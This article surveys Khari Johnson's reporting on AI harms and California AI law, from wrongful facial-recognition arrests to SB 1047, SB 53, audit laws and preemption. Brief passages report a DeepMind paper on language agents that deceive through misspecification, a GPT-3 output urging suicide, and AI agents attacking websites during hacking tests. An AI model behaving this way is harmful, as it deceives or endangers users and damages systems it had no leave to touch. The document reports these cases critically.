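# Khari Johnson's Reporting on California AI Legislation and AI Accountability

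## Johnson's career and his earlier reporting on AI harms

Khari Johnson is an American journalist who reports on artificial intelligence and the laws that govern it. He works for CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California policy, and for The Markup, a technology publication now part of CalMatters. Since 2024 he has followed the California Legislature's AI bills, the software state agencies use to make decisions about people, and the companies that lobby on both.

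Johnson, a San Diego native, started in local news. From 2010 to 2014 he edited the Imperial Beach site of Patch, a network of community news outlets. He wrote a column there that explained city council agendas in plain English before each meeting, according to the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab at the University of Virginia, where he later held a fellowship. In 2016 he became the first hire for the AI Channel at VentureBeat, a technology business site, and wrote its column *AI Weekly*. He then became a senior staff writer at WIRED. CalMatters later hired him as its first technology reporter, according to Talking Biz News.

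According to his CalMatters staff biography, Johnson first covered AI as a consumer technology story "driven by products and profit", but human rights abuses and extreme imbalances of power gradually turned him toward technology's effects on the public. He says he now aims to tell stories about people harmed by AI and to demand accountability, and he asks readers who know such people to get in touch. A reporter who looks for people harmed by a system will find real failures, often ones that nobody else has documented, but his cases are not a representative sample and cannot show how often the system fails.

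### VentureBeat: who should check the companies

In May 2020, Johnson criticized Google in VentureBeat's *A fight for the soul of machine learning* for cutting back on diversity initiatives while reporters were linking surveillance startups to white supremacist groups. He objected on both moral and practical grounds, arguing that hiring people from varied backgrounds is one way to catch bias in an AI system before it reaches the public.

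Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December. Google had wanted her to withdraw a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models, programs that learn to produce language from huge quantities of text. In VentureBeat's *Timnit Gebru*, an interview conducted a week after she left, she was less sure of the cause than many of her supporters. She said the paper may have had something to do with it, or may have been an excuse. She was more certain that industry's heavy funding of the main research conferences created an inherent conflict of interest, though she still thought companies should do research.

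Johnson covered the policy side the following week in VentureBeat's *From whistleblower laws to unions*, interviewing specialists in AI, law and technology policy. Christina Colclough, director of the Why Not Lab, wanted outside auditors to check algorithms for legal compliance. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, called existing whistleblower protection "totally insufficient" because a company can silence an employee by declaring the information proprietary. She expected the problem to grow as government agencies bought AI services from private firms.

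The people he interviewed agreed that Google had made a mistake but disagreed about remedies. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an auditing startup, thought whistleblowing should be a last resort and that companies should first give employees a way to dissent. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who ran a public technology project at Columbia University, asked which workers a whistleblower protection law would protect, and preferred a broad labor coalition that included Uber drivers and content moderators. Jasmine McNealy of the University of Florida had recently accepted Google money for ethics research and doubted that public universities could afford to refuse it.

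Johnson wrote throughout the article that Google had fired Gebru, without mentioning that the company disputed this. She had announced her firing on Twitter, but Google told its employees that she had resigned, according to Outlook India's *Artificial Intelligence Researcher Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Sparks Ethics, Bias Concerns*. Katyal's legal argument about secrecy holds either way.

In March 2021, a group of Google employees cited the article when they wrote to Congress and state lawmakers asking for whistleblower protection for AI ethics researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. The group also asked academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited.

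That same week, Johnson argued in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that companies will not restrain themselves when fairness costs them money, so outsiders must restrain them. He discussed the Google letter alongside a nine-month investigation of Facebook by Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review. Hao had found that after complaints from conservative politicians, Facebook's responsible AI team worked on algorithmic bias instead of disinformation and polarization. One researcher told her about an order to block a detection algorithm that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Johnson also included Facebook's response. Its chief technology officer called the core of the story incorrect without disputing particular facts, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, alleged errors that Hao and her editor looked for and did not find.

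The column also says that audits at businesses such as HireVue, which sells hiring software, had shown that "there are a lot of different ways to audit an algorithm." This complicates the column's own remedy, because a law that orders an audit without saying what the auditor must examine, or who pays, may change very little. Two companies' failures are also thin evidence that no company can regulate itself. Johnson, who had been covering US national AI strategy, could still point to support from an unlikely source. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had just recommended audits and a channel for reporting "irresponsible AI development" alongside $40 billion in federal spending.

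His coverage of GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, drew on research papers. In April 2021, in VentureBeat's *Researchers detail systemic issues and risk to society in language models*, he reported on a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, about "language agents", AI systems that act through text. The paper focused on misspecification, which occurs when developers train a model on data or toward a goal that differs from what they want, and the model then deceives or discriminates without anyone intending it. The researchers also feared "value lock-in", in which widely used systems repeat existing norms and make them harder to challenge.

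Johnson opened by writing that DeepMind had discovered major flaws in the output of models like GPT-3. This claim is stronger than the passages he went on to quote, which express beliefs about risk. His most alarming example, in which GPT-3 told a person to commit suicide, came from work published the previous autumn. The article's firmest numbers come from a separate audit of five multilingual datasets used for machine translation. More than 50 volunteers checked samples in 205 languages and found that in 87 of them less than half of the data was usable.

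Johnson had also covered an October 2020 meeting where researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed model of its type. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the discussion. Johnson reported that the group thought the companies with the largest models had only months to set standards for their use. All of this concerns the systems of 2020 and 2021, which later models have since replaced.

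### Wrongful arrests

Johnson worried about governments' use of AI as much as companies'. In an August 2020 edition of VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, he reviewed a month of setbacks for official algorithms. A British appeal court had ruled police use of facial recognition in South Wales unlawful, partly because the force had not verified that the software was free of race or gender bias. An exam-grading algorithm had marked down students from disadvantaged backgrounds, and the government backed down after protests. Johnson asked whether the public might bring about the next "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, once enough people had experienced AI as something officials used against them. People in the field usually expected a technical limit to cause it.

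In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2020), Johnson described the arrests of Robert Williams in Detroit and Nijeer Parks, a Black man in New Jersey, and wrote that software from Clearview AI had identified Parks. Parks had been arrested, but Johnson's only source for the detail about Clearview was a report by the news site NJ.com. NJ.com later removed the mention of Clearview, and VentureBeat ran a correction in April 2021.

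At WIRED, Johnson went directly to Williams, Parks and Michael Oliver to tell their stories in "How Wrongful Arrests Based on AI Derailed 3 Men's Lives" (2022). He returned to all three in June 2024 in The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police* (2024), where he explained how a search becomes an arrest.

Police begin with a picture of a suspect, usually a still from a security camera. Facial recognition software compares it with a database of mug shots or driver's license photographs, which can hold millions of faces, and returns a list of possible matches. An officer picks one and shows that person's photograph to a witness. If the witness agrees that this is the suspect, police can cite the identification in a warrant request. The software is less accurate for people with dark skin and some other groups, and when the camera image is poor or the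 database photograph is old.

Results also depend on the similarity threshold, which sets how alike two faces must be to count as a match. According to Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026), a lower threshold gives police more leads but also more mistaken identifications, such as that of Angela Lipps, while a higher one may miss a real offender.

Detroit police were investigating the theft of watches worth thousands of dollars when facial recognition software matched surveillance video to a photograph of Williams in a state database. Investigators put the photograph in a lineup with five others and showed it to a security guard, who chose Williams. A witness is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but the guard could not do so because she had seen only a surveillance image, not the theft. She was repeating the software's comparison, with a lookalike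 placed in front of her. Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The search result had carried disclaimers, as Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested* noted, but investigators went ahead anyway.

In a similar case, police accused Oliver of assaulting a high school teacher. His attorney, David Robinson, told California senators that the warrant request rested entirely on a supposed match and a photo lineup, and that the detective had done no other investigation. The detective had been warned that the match was an "investigative lead only". Robinson blamed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own checking. Parks spent nearly a year fighting charges that he had stolen from a hotel gift shop and almost hit an officer with a stolen vehicle, until a receipt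 cleared him. Johnson also reported on Alonzo Sawyer, who spent nine days in jail near Baltimore even though police there had also been told not to rely on a match alone.

This is why the three men opposed a 2024 California bill that would have barred police from using a match as the only reason for an arrest. Williams said the Detroit police had done exactly what the bill required.

Johnson also reported the views of police and industry. The California Police Chiefs Association said face recognition had helped find the culprits in serious crimes, including a shooting at a newspaper's headquarters in Maryland. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, agreed that a match alone should never lead to an arrest and supported the bill for that reason. The police chiefs' examples are a fair reason not to dismiss the technology as useless, but they don't address what happens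 after a wrong match. The main disagreement is over what counts as corroboration. A lineup built around the software's candidate looks like a second piece of evidence but largely repeats the first. Detroit came close to conceding this when it settled with Williams later that June and agreed to stop basing lineups on a facial recognition lead alone.

It is much harder to say how common such arrests are. A Washington Post investigation, summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 896*, found at least eight people harmed. The true figure could be far higher, because prosecutors tend to rely on the eyewitness in court and the defense may never learn that anyone ran a search. The Innocence Project's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* quotes James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, as saying that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people "96% of the time". This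 was his estimate, not a measured error rate, and his department said it did not use the technology that way.

### LaMDA and the "sentient AI" argument

In June 2022 Google suspended an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had said publicly that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences of its own. Within days, Johnson argued in a WIRED essay, "LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap", that the debate drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing to people. He quoted Gebru, who wanted the public to think about human welfare before robot rights, and Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, who thought that talk of sentience encouraged people to trust their impressions over evidence and helped companies sell products. Bloomberg News' *Google Debate Over 'Sentient' Bots Overshadows Deeper AI Issues* (2022) reported that other researchers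 also saw more pressing issues, including prejudice, the exploitation of workers who help train AI, and the power of a few large companies.

This was a reasonable judgment about that month's news. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any, so Lemoine's conversations were weak evidence that it had them. But the essay is about where attention should go, which doesn't settle whether an AI system could ever be harmed. If one could, the people who built it would have strong reason to call the question a distraction, and Johnson's argument about self-regulation would apply to them.

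Johnson's later work also covers harms linked to what users believe about a machine's inner life. People respond to a chatbot that seems to have feelings, and this can hurt them even if it has none. For The Markup, he reported on an assessment in which Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, concluded that AI companions can worsen addiction and self-harm and that the law should keep children away from them.

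### From principles to California bills

Johnson also covered attempts to turn complaints like these into rules, and his later reporting on Sacramento returned to several of the same questions, including who gets to inspect a system and whether the public knows it exists. His Gebru analysis had noted that Amsterdam and Helsinki kept public registries of the algorithms their governments used, and that a California ballot measure, which voters rejected in November 2020, would have required outside audits of the risk scores used in place of cash bail. At WIRED he followed the European Union's AI Act, which puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses, so companies fought over which uses belonged on the list. In October 2022 he covered the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that had no force of law and didn't specify who would enforce them.

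An *automated decision system* is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace a human decision. Examples include programs that score apartment applicants and programs that flag unemployment claims as possible fraud. AB 302, a 2023 California law that requires a yearly inventory of such systems in state agencies, does not count spam filters or calculators. It defines a system as *high-risk* if it affects decisions with legal or similarly significant effect, such as access to jobs, housing, education or health care. The word "assist" matters because software can influence a decision that a person makes. In Oliver's case, a Detroit detective decided to seek the arrest, but software had selected whom he looked at.

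A California bill begins when a member of the 80-seat Assembly or the 40-seat Senate introduces it, which gives it the prefix AB or SB. One or more policy committees then hold hearings, take testimony and often amend the text. If the bill would cost the state money, it next goes to the appropriations committee, which places the more expensive bills on its suspense file. Twice a year, the committee goes through this list, often hundreds of bills, in a single hearing. The chair announces which bills pass, which pass with amendments and which go no further. The committee takes no testimony at this stage, and members don't have to explain why they stopped a bill.

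A surviving bill needs a majority of all members on the floor, 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate, and then goes through the same steps in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again. A bill that passes its early votes easily can still fail. The facial recognition bill that Williams opposed cleared the Assembly without opposition and its first Senate committee unanimously. But more than 70 organizations joined the campaign against it, according to ACLU California Action (2024), and it never became law.

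A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He usually has 12 days to decide, or about a month for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but lawmakers have not done so in more than four decades, so a veto is final in practice. A veto ended SB 1047, the 2024 bill on safety testing for the most expensive AI models.

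## His coverage of frontier AI bills and limits on state power

SB 1047 drew more hostility from technology companies than any other California AI bill in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Johnson covered the fight in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, which The Markup published in August, days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee announced which bills would leave its suspense file.

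The bill dealt with *frontier models*, the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models. It covered those that cost more than $100 million to train or needed more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack public infrastructure, cause mass casualties or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Employees and contractors who reported dangers would have gained legal protection. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public cloud for building and hosting AI, as an alternative to renting computers from a handful of big companies.

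### The case for whistleblowers

Johnson quoted hostile letters from Meta and Google near the top, but he gave the first long passage to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI earlier that year. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues, which doesn't address his claim about India. Johnson cited only Kokotajlo for the episode.

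Existing law mainly protected employees who reported that a company had broken state law. An employee who found that a model could help make a weapon might have had no violation to report, and so no protection. SB 1047 would have let that employee report any model capable of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and would have stopped employers from blocking the disclosure. The provision also addressed Katyal's complaint to Johnson in 2020 that companies could silence people by calling information proprietary.

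Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, helped strengthen these protections that June. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had just asked for them in a public letter, and Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign nondisparagement agreements or forfeit stock options that could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had since removed those terms.

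Johnson noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters that barely mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections. When he asked about them, Google declined to comment, Meta declined to make its California policy lead available, and OpenAI pointed him to an earlier statement. The companies' silence suggests that whistleblower protection was never the main obstacle, but this is weak evidence, since they may have saved their effort for the provisions that would affect them most. Whistleblower protection was among the parts of the bill that Wiener brought back the following year.

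### Startups and open source

The companies argued mostly about testing and safety rules. In a letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator, more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Supporters replied that hardly any startup would spend $100 million on training a model.

This doesn't answer the stronger version of the objection, which concerns open source models. Developers release these models free for others to use and modify, and startups build on them because they are cheap. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing them if the law might hold them responsible for what others did with the code. Its own Llama models had more than 300 million downloads, so a rule that changed Meta's behavior could affect many businesses far below the threshold. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted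 that foreign open source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The veto left his prediction untested, but three of the top six models in the ranking he cited already came from China, before any California regulation.

Wiener had a stronger answer to the founders' claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill required developers to send test results to the state, and they would commit perjury if they lied about the results, but not if they failed to foresee what a criminal might do. He also said he had amended the bill to cover only major AI labs and had no confidence in Congress to act. The labs' safety commitments to the White House and at international meetings were voluntary, and Wiener pointed out that nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. He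 answered predictions of an exodus by recalling that people had said the same about California's 2018 privacy law.

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including dropping a proposed state office that would review developers' certifications and accredit auditors. Wiener said he was open to that. Kokotajlo thought the bill was a step in the right direction but not enough.

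### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September. Johnson may or may not have written the CalMatters story about the veto, which CALÓ News republished. According to the story, Newsom thought the bill could hold back useful innovation, would regulate AI needlessly in low-risk situations and wasn't backed by enough research. He also objected to the $100 million threshold because cheaper systems can be harmful too. He was open to a California-only law if it was based on "empirical evidence and science".

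Google, Meta, OpenAI, the state Chamber of Commerce and eight members of California's congressional delegation had opposed the bill. Its supporters were an odd coalition of Elon Musk, the Screen Actors Guild, the Service Employees International Union, the National Organization for Women, Anthropic and former employees of AI companies. In one poll, 59% of California voters supported it.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms can be consistent. If a governor wants to regulate AI by how people use it, a cost threshold is too broad because it covers an expensive model used for harmless work, and too narrow because it misses a cheap one used to decide who gets a job. But a model that could help someone make a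 biological weapon is dangerous however ordinary customers use it, and this was the risk the bill addressed. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the bill could still be amended.

Alondra Nelson, who had helped write the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, liked the testing requirement but was disappointed that the bill left out threats to civil rights and the need to protect people from AI at work. For example, a rule for models costing $100 million would almost certainly not have covered the facial recognition software that led police to Robert Williams, one of the wrongful arrests Johnson had reported. Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on discrimination failed the same year.

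### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier models. Before they reported, Wiener introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, in early 2025. It included only whistleblower protections and the public cloud, according to The Markup's *California Is Considering 30 New AI Regulations. Trump Wants None*. The group's draft report in March recommended outside evaluation of advanced models and more openness about risks, as LAist's *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* reported. Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose organization had cosponsored bills on AI in elections, thought the draft mostly urged California to wait and see. But Wiener used it to expand the bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the final text to the working group that followed the veto.

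Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law mainly requires disclosure. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) says that a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it uses national and international standards and accepted industry practice. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the framework must also explain how the company judges whether a model poses a *catastrophic risk*, meaning serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and how it would reduce that risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins called SB 53 a streamlined successor to SB 1047.

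| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train or exceed a computing threshold | Developers above a computing threshold, with fuller duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Dangerous capabilities | Developers must test for them and add safeguards | Large developers must publish their own approach to assessing and reducing the risk |
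| Reports to the state | Test results, with perjury for lying (August 2024 text) | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Outside checks | A state office accredits auditors (August 2024 text) | Developers summarize outside evaluations in public reports |
| Whistleblowers | May report models capable of critical harm to the attorney general or labor commissioner | May disclose significant health and safety risks, and may sue over retaliation |
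| CalCompute | Creates a public cloud | Creates a consortium to plan one |

The change to the testing requirement matters most. SB 1047 specified what developers had to test for, while SB 53 largely lets each company write its own plan. A company could comply with a weak plan, but outsiders can now read it, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for violations. The San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments had weakened key provisions, and critics saw loopholes in the state's power to police safety. Newsom objected to a cost threshold in 2024, but a year later he accepted thresholds based on computing power and revenue.

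Johnson himself wrote little about SB 53. Rachael Myrow wrote KQED's story on the signing, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Johnson's clearest piece on the bill is a short explainer from before Newsom's decision, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. It reports that Anthropic supported the bill despite preferring federal rules, while OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it and wanted a national policy. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener said he had not received that help in 2024, and the change probably explains much of the different outcome.

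The explainer makes the bill sound closer to SB 1047 than it was. Johnson wrote that it required companies to test models for their ability to assist crimes such as biological attacks, but its central requirement was to publish and follow a plan for dealing with such risks. He also wrote that only companies making at least $500 million a year had to comply, but according to MultiState, smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report too.

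### The audit laws of 2026

SB 53 left companies to describe their own safety work without requiring anyone else to check it. A *third-party audit*, an assessment of an AI system by someone other than its developer or user, could provide that check. Johnson's sources had been asking for such audits since he wrote for VentureBeat. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on third-party audits.

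AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires a state agency to open a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with a special state designation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the July version, McNerney wanted a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced standard for systems that do substantially better. Specially designated organizations could judge whether a system met the advanced standard. A company would not become liable merely because it missed a standard.

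Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that an earlier version of AB 1405 "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". California is therefore deciding who may work as an auditor before it requires any company to be audited. Illinois did the reverse in July 2026, when it became the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, as MLex (2026) reported.

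The definition of an audit also seems to have narrowed. In July, it included checking whether an AI system or model itself complied with state law. Xinhua describes the final version as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes or systems" needed for compliance. An auditor could find a company's procedures adequate without learning much about what its model can do.

In October 2026, Lost Coast Outpost ran Johnson's article on the people who would do this work, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All*. He linked the sudden interest in them to a run of incidents that year in which AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluations. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries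 backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluation.

He spent part of the article on a problem with this arrangement, which is that AI companies contract with the evaluators who judge them. Bauer-Kahan told him that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", and she wondered what they avoid saying to keep their access. Her account is secondhand and names nobody, but the incentive is clear. The July version of SB 813 listed conflicts of interest among the reasons for suspending an auditor. Anthropic had proposed that evaluators hold no financial interest in the developer and be largely free to publish their concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both ideas would help, but under Anthropic's plan the developer would still engage the evaluator, so evaluators who wanted repeat business would still have a reason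 to be lenient.

Newsom had also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. Johnson reported that they were due to answer in November.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both audit laws, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and SB 53. BSA, a software industry trade group, objected that California was building its own system while national and international standards were still developing. MLex quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying the company would still prefer Congress to require such assessments.

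### The election deepfake laws

Some California AI laws that Newsom signs do not survive in court. In September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed several bills on *deepfakes*, realistic audio, images or video made or altered with software. CalMatters reporting mentioned the legal challenge to these laws only briefly. The Markup noted in early 2025 that Musk's company X was contesting them.

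AB 2839 banned political ads with deceptive digital content within 120 days of an election unless they were labeled as manipulated, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Any person could sue for damages. Federal judge John Mendez blocked the law in October 2024, weeks after it took effect. Fortune (2024) reported that he accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks but thought the law probably violated the First Amendment, and called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". A separate rule that requires candidates and political committees to disclose their use of AI in ads stayed in force.

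AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025, in a case brought by X, other platforms and content creators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He based his decision on Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025).

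Mendez (2025) made his block on AB 2839 permanent later that month in *Kohls v. Bonta*, ruling for plaintiffs including Christopher Kohls, who publishes as "Mr. Reagan", and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. He found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The two August rulings left California unable to enforce either law.

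The two laws failed for different reasons, and the difference matters for later bills. Congress cannot make a law like AB 2839 valid, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. A federal statute preempted AB 2655, and Congress could change that statute or pass new ones that preempt many more state laws.

### Federal preemption

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI and to urge Congress to override their laws with federal law, which is called *federal preemption*. Johnson covered the order the same day in The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* (2025). He thought California had the most to lose, because it has passed more AI laws than any other state since 2016. Stanford researchers counted 42 of these laws, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and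 Consumer Advocates*.

The executive order told the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to challenge state AI laws, which an executive order can't repeal, and called for model legislation that Congress could pass to override them. The proposed legislation would exempt laws on children's safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The order also told agencies to explore withholding grants from states that kept regulating AI. Johnson calculated that California could lose up to $1.8 billion in broadband money, much of it already committed to projects that would connect more than 300,000 people.

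Trump argued that businesses shouldn't have to obey different laws in different states and that these differences put the country at a disadvantage against its rivals. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had pressed for limits on state regulation and celebrated the order. Johnson gave opponents more space. State Senator Tom Umberg said the order removed protections without creating any. Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, told CalMatters that states would not need their own laws if the federal government were serious about regulating AI.

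Johnson also cited polls in which about four in five Californians, and a similar share of Americans, put safety ahead of innovation. The polls are evidence that people want rules, but not that they want the state rather than the federal government to write them. He also cited a count by the Transparency Coalition, which is better evidence that state regulation was not peculiar to California. It found that 27 states had passed more than 70 AI laws that year, with support from both parties. Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas ranked next after California.

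Congress had already failed twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws. Republicans first tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but some of them worried about losing laws against child sexual abuse material and a Tennessee law that protects country musicians. A second attempt failed the week before Trump signed the order.

In July 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require third-party audits of frontier developers nationwide. It would also override state laws that impose new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for frontier risks. The override would threaten much of SB 53 and any audit requirement California might add. MLex reported that the bill had not advanced by September 10. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expected more states to follow California in 2027.

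In a later story listed by Jefferson Public Radio, Johnson reports that the Trump administration told California to give up net neutrality and other state internet rules to receive $1.4 billion in broadband money. Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from favoring some online traffic over the rest, so the demand reaches beyond AI.

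## How he checked California's account of its own AI use

The federal legislation that Trump's executive order called for would leave states free to set rules for their own use of AI. California already had such a rule in AB 302, its 2023 inventory law. Johnson compared the first two inventories with what was already known about the software state agencies used.

### Who decides what is high-risk

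AB 302 covers more than what most people would call AI. It includes statistical modeling and data analytics that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, so a formula that adds up points from a criminal record can count. A system is high-risk only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the law lists housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as example areas. An agency that reports a system must describe the personal data the system uses and what the agency does to limit errors and discrimination.

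The California Department of Technology runs the survey, but each agency decides whether its own software qualifies, usually through its chief information officer. An agency that answers yes must fill in a long entry, answer follow-up questions and have its system named in a public report, while an agency that answers no doesn't have to explain anything further.

The California Department of Technology published the first inventory in January 2025. It had surveyed 204 agencies and received 198 responses, and no agency reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025). In the same document, the department gave fraud detection as an example of what automated decision systems do well.

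Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law later asked for the data behind this result. In a guest commentary for CalMatters, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, they wrote that they received a single spreadsheet with a column labeled "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system) and "no" beside each agency. If agencies took the label literally, they were denying that they used any such system, high-risk or not.

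### Johnson's evidence against the zero

Johnson reported the result on May 28, 2025, in *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*, and cited three pieces of evidence against it.

The first was the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, which scores most prisoners when they enter and leave prison. One of its tools is COMPAS, a commercial assessment program. Criminal justice is on the law's list, so it is hard to see how the department could have answered no.

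The second was the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. In late 2020 it stopped payments on a huge number of claims after Thomson Reuters software scored them for fraud. When Johnson asked whether the department still used the algorithm, it refused to tell him, saying the information could help criminals.

That refusal looks odd given the department's own publications. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2023) named Pondera, a Thomson Reuters business unit, as a continuing partner that cross-checked new unemployment claims. Its undated *Fraud Tools Assessment Annual Report* describes Thomson Reuters as a fraud detection tool that screens for things such as mailing addresses and whether a claimant is in jail. Neither document proves that the department was using the 2020 scoring method in 2025. But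 the department had already made the vendor and the purpose public, and Johnson's story would have been stronger if he had cited this.

His third piece of evidence was a set of cost estimates. In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had proposed, in AB 2930, that state agencies assess the risks of algorithms that make "consequential decisions" about people. Legislative staff analyzed the proposal three times and concluded that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. A source familiar with the analyses, who spoke anonymously for fear of professional consequences, saw little difference between a consequential decision and a high-risk one and said, "There's no way those two things can be true."

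This is the weakest of the three because staff may have included software in their cost estimates that agencies had not yet bought. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley law professor who had worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, agreed that the estimates might reflect future plans. The staff who wrote the analyses did not answer Johnson's requests for comment, so he could not find out what they had counted.

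Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told Johnson that the count of zero reflected only what agencies had reported to his department. Even when an agency had a contract for a system, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it". When Johnson asked whether the prison and unemployment software qualified, Porat said it was up to the agencies to interpret the law. He could not fully explain the cost estimates, but suggested that agencies might be considering systems for the future. Porat was candid, and he conceded most of Johnson's case. His department had told the Legislature that its inventory "revealed no high-risk ADS being used", when it knew only that no agency had reported any.

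### How many people lost benefits

Johnson's figures for the 2020 freeze vary. He opened his 2025 story by writing that the state used predictive technology "to deny 600,000 people unemployment benefits". Further down, he wrote that the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people and later confirmed that 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. In June 2026 he wrote that the system had "paused benefits for 600,000 Californians".

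The longer version in the 2025 story is correct. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), the department hired a consultant in December 2020 to review nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million as possibly fraudulent, and the department stopped paying them without warning anyone. Workers had to prove their identity through a new online service or lose their accounts. 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without money. The Legislative Analyst had given the same figures earlier that year, as quoted in CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022).

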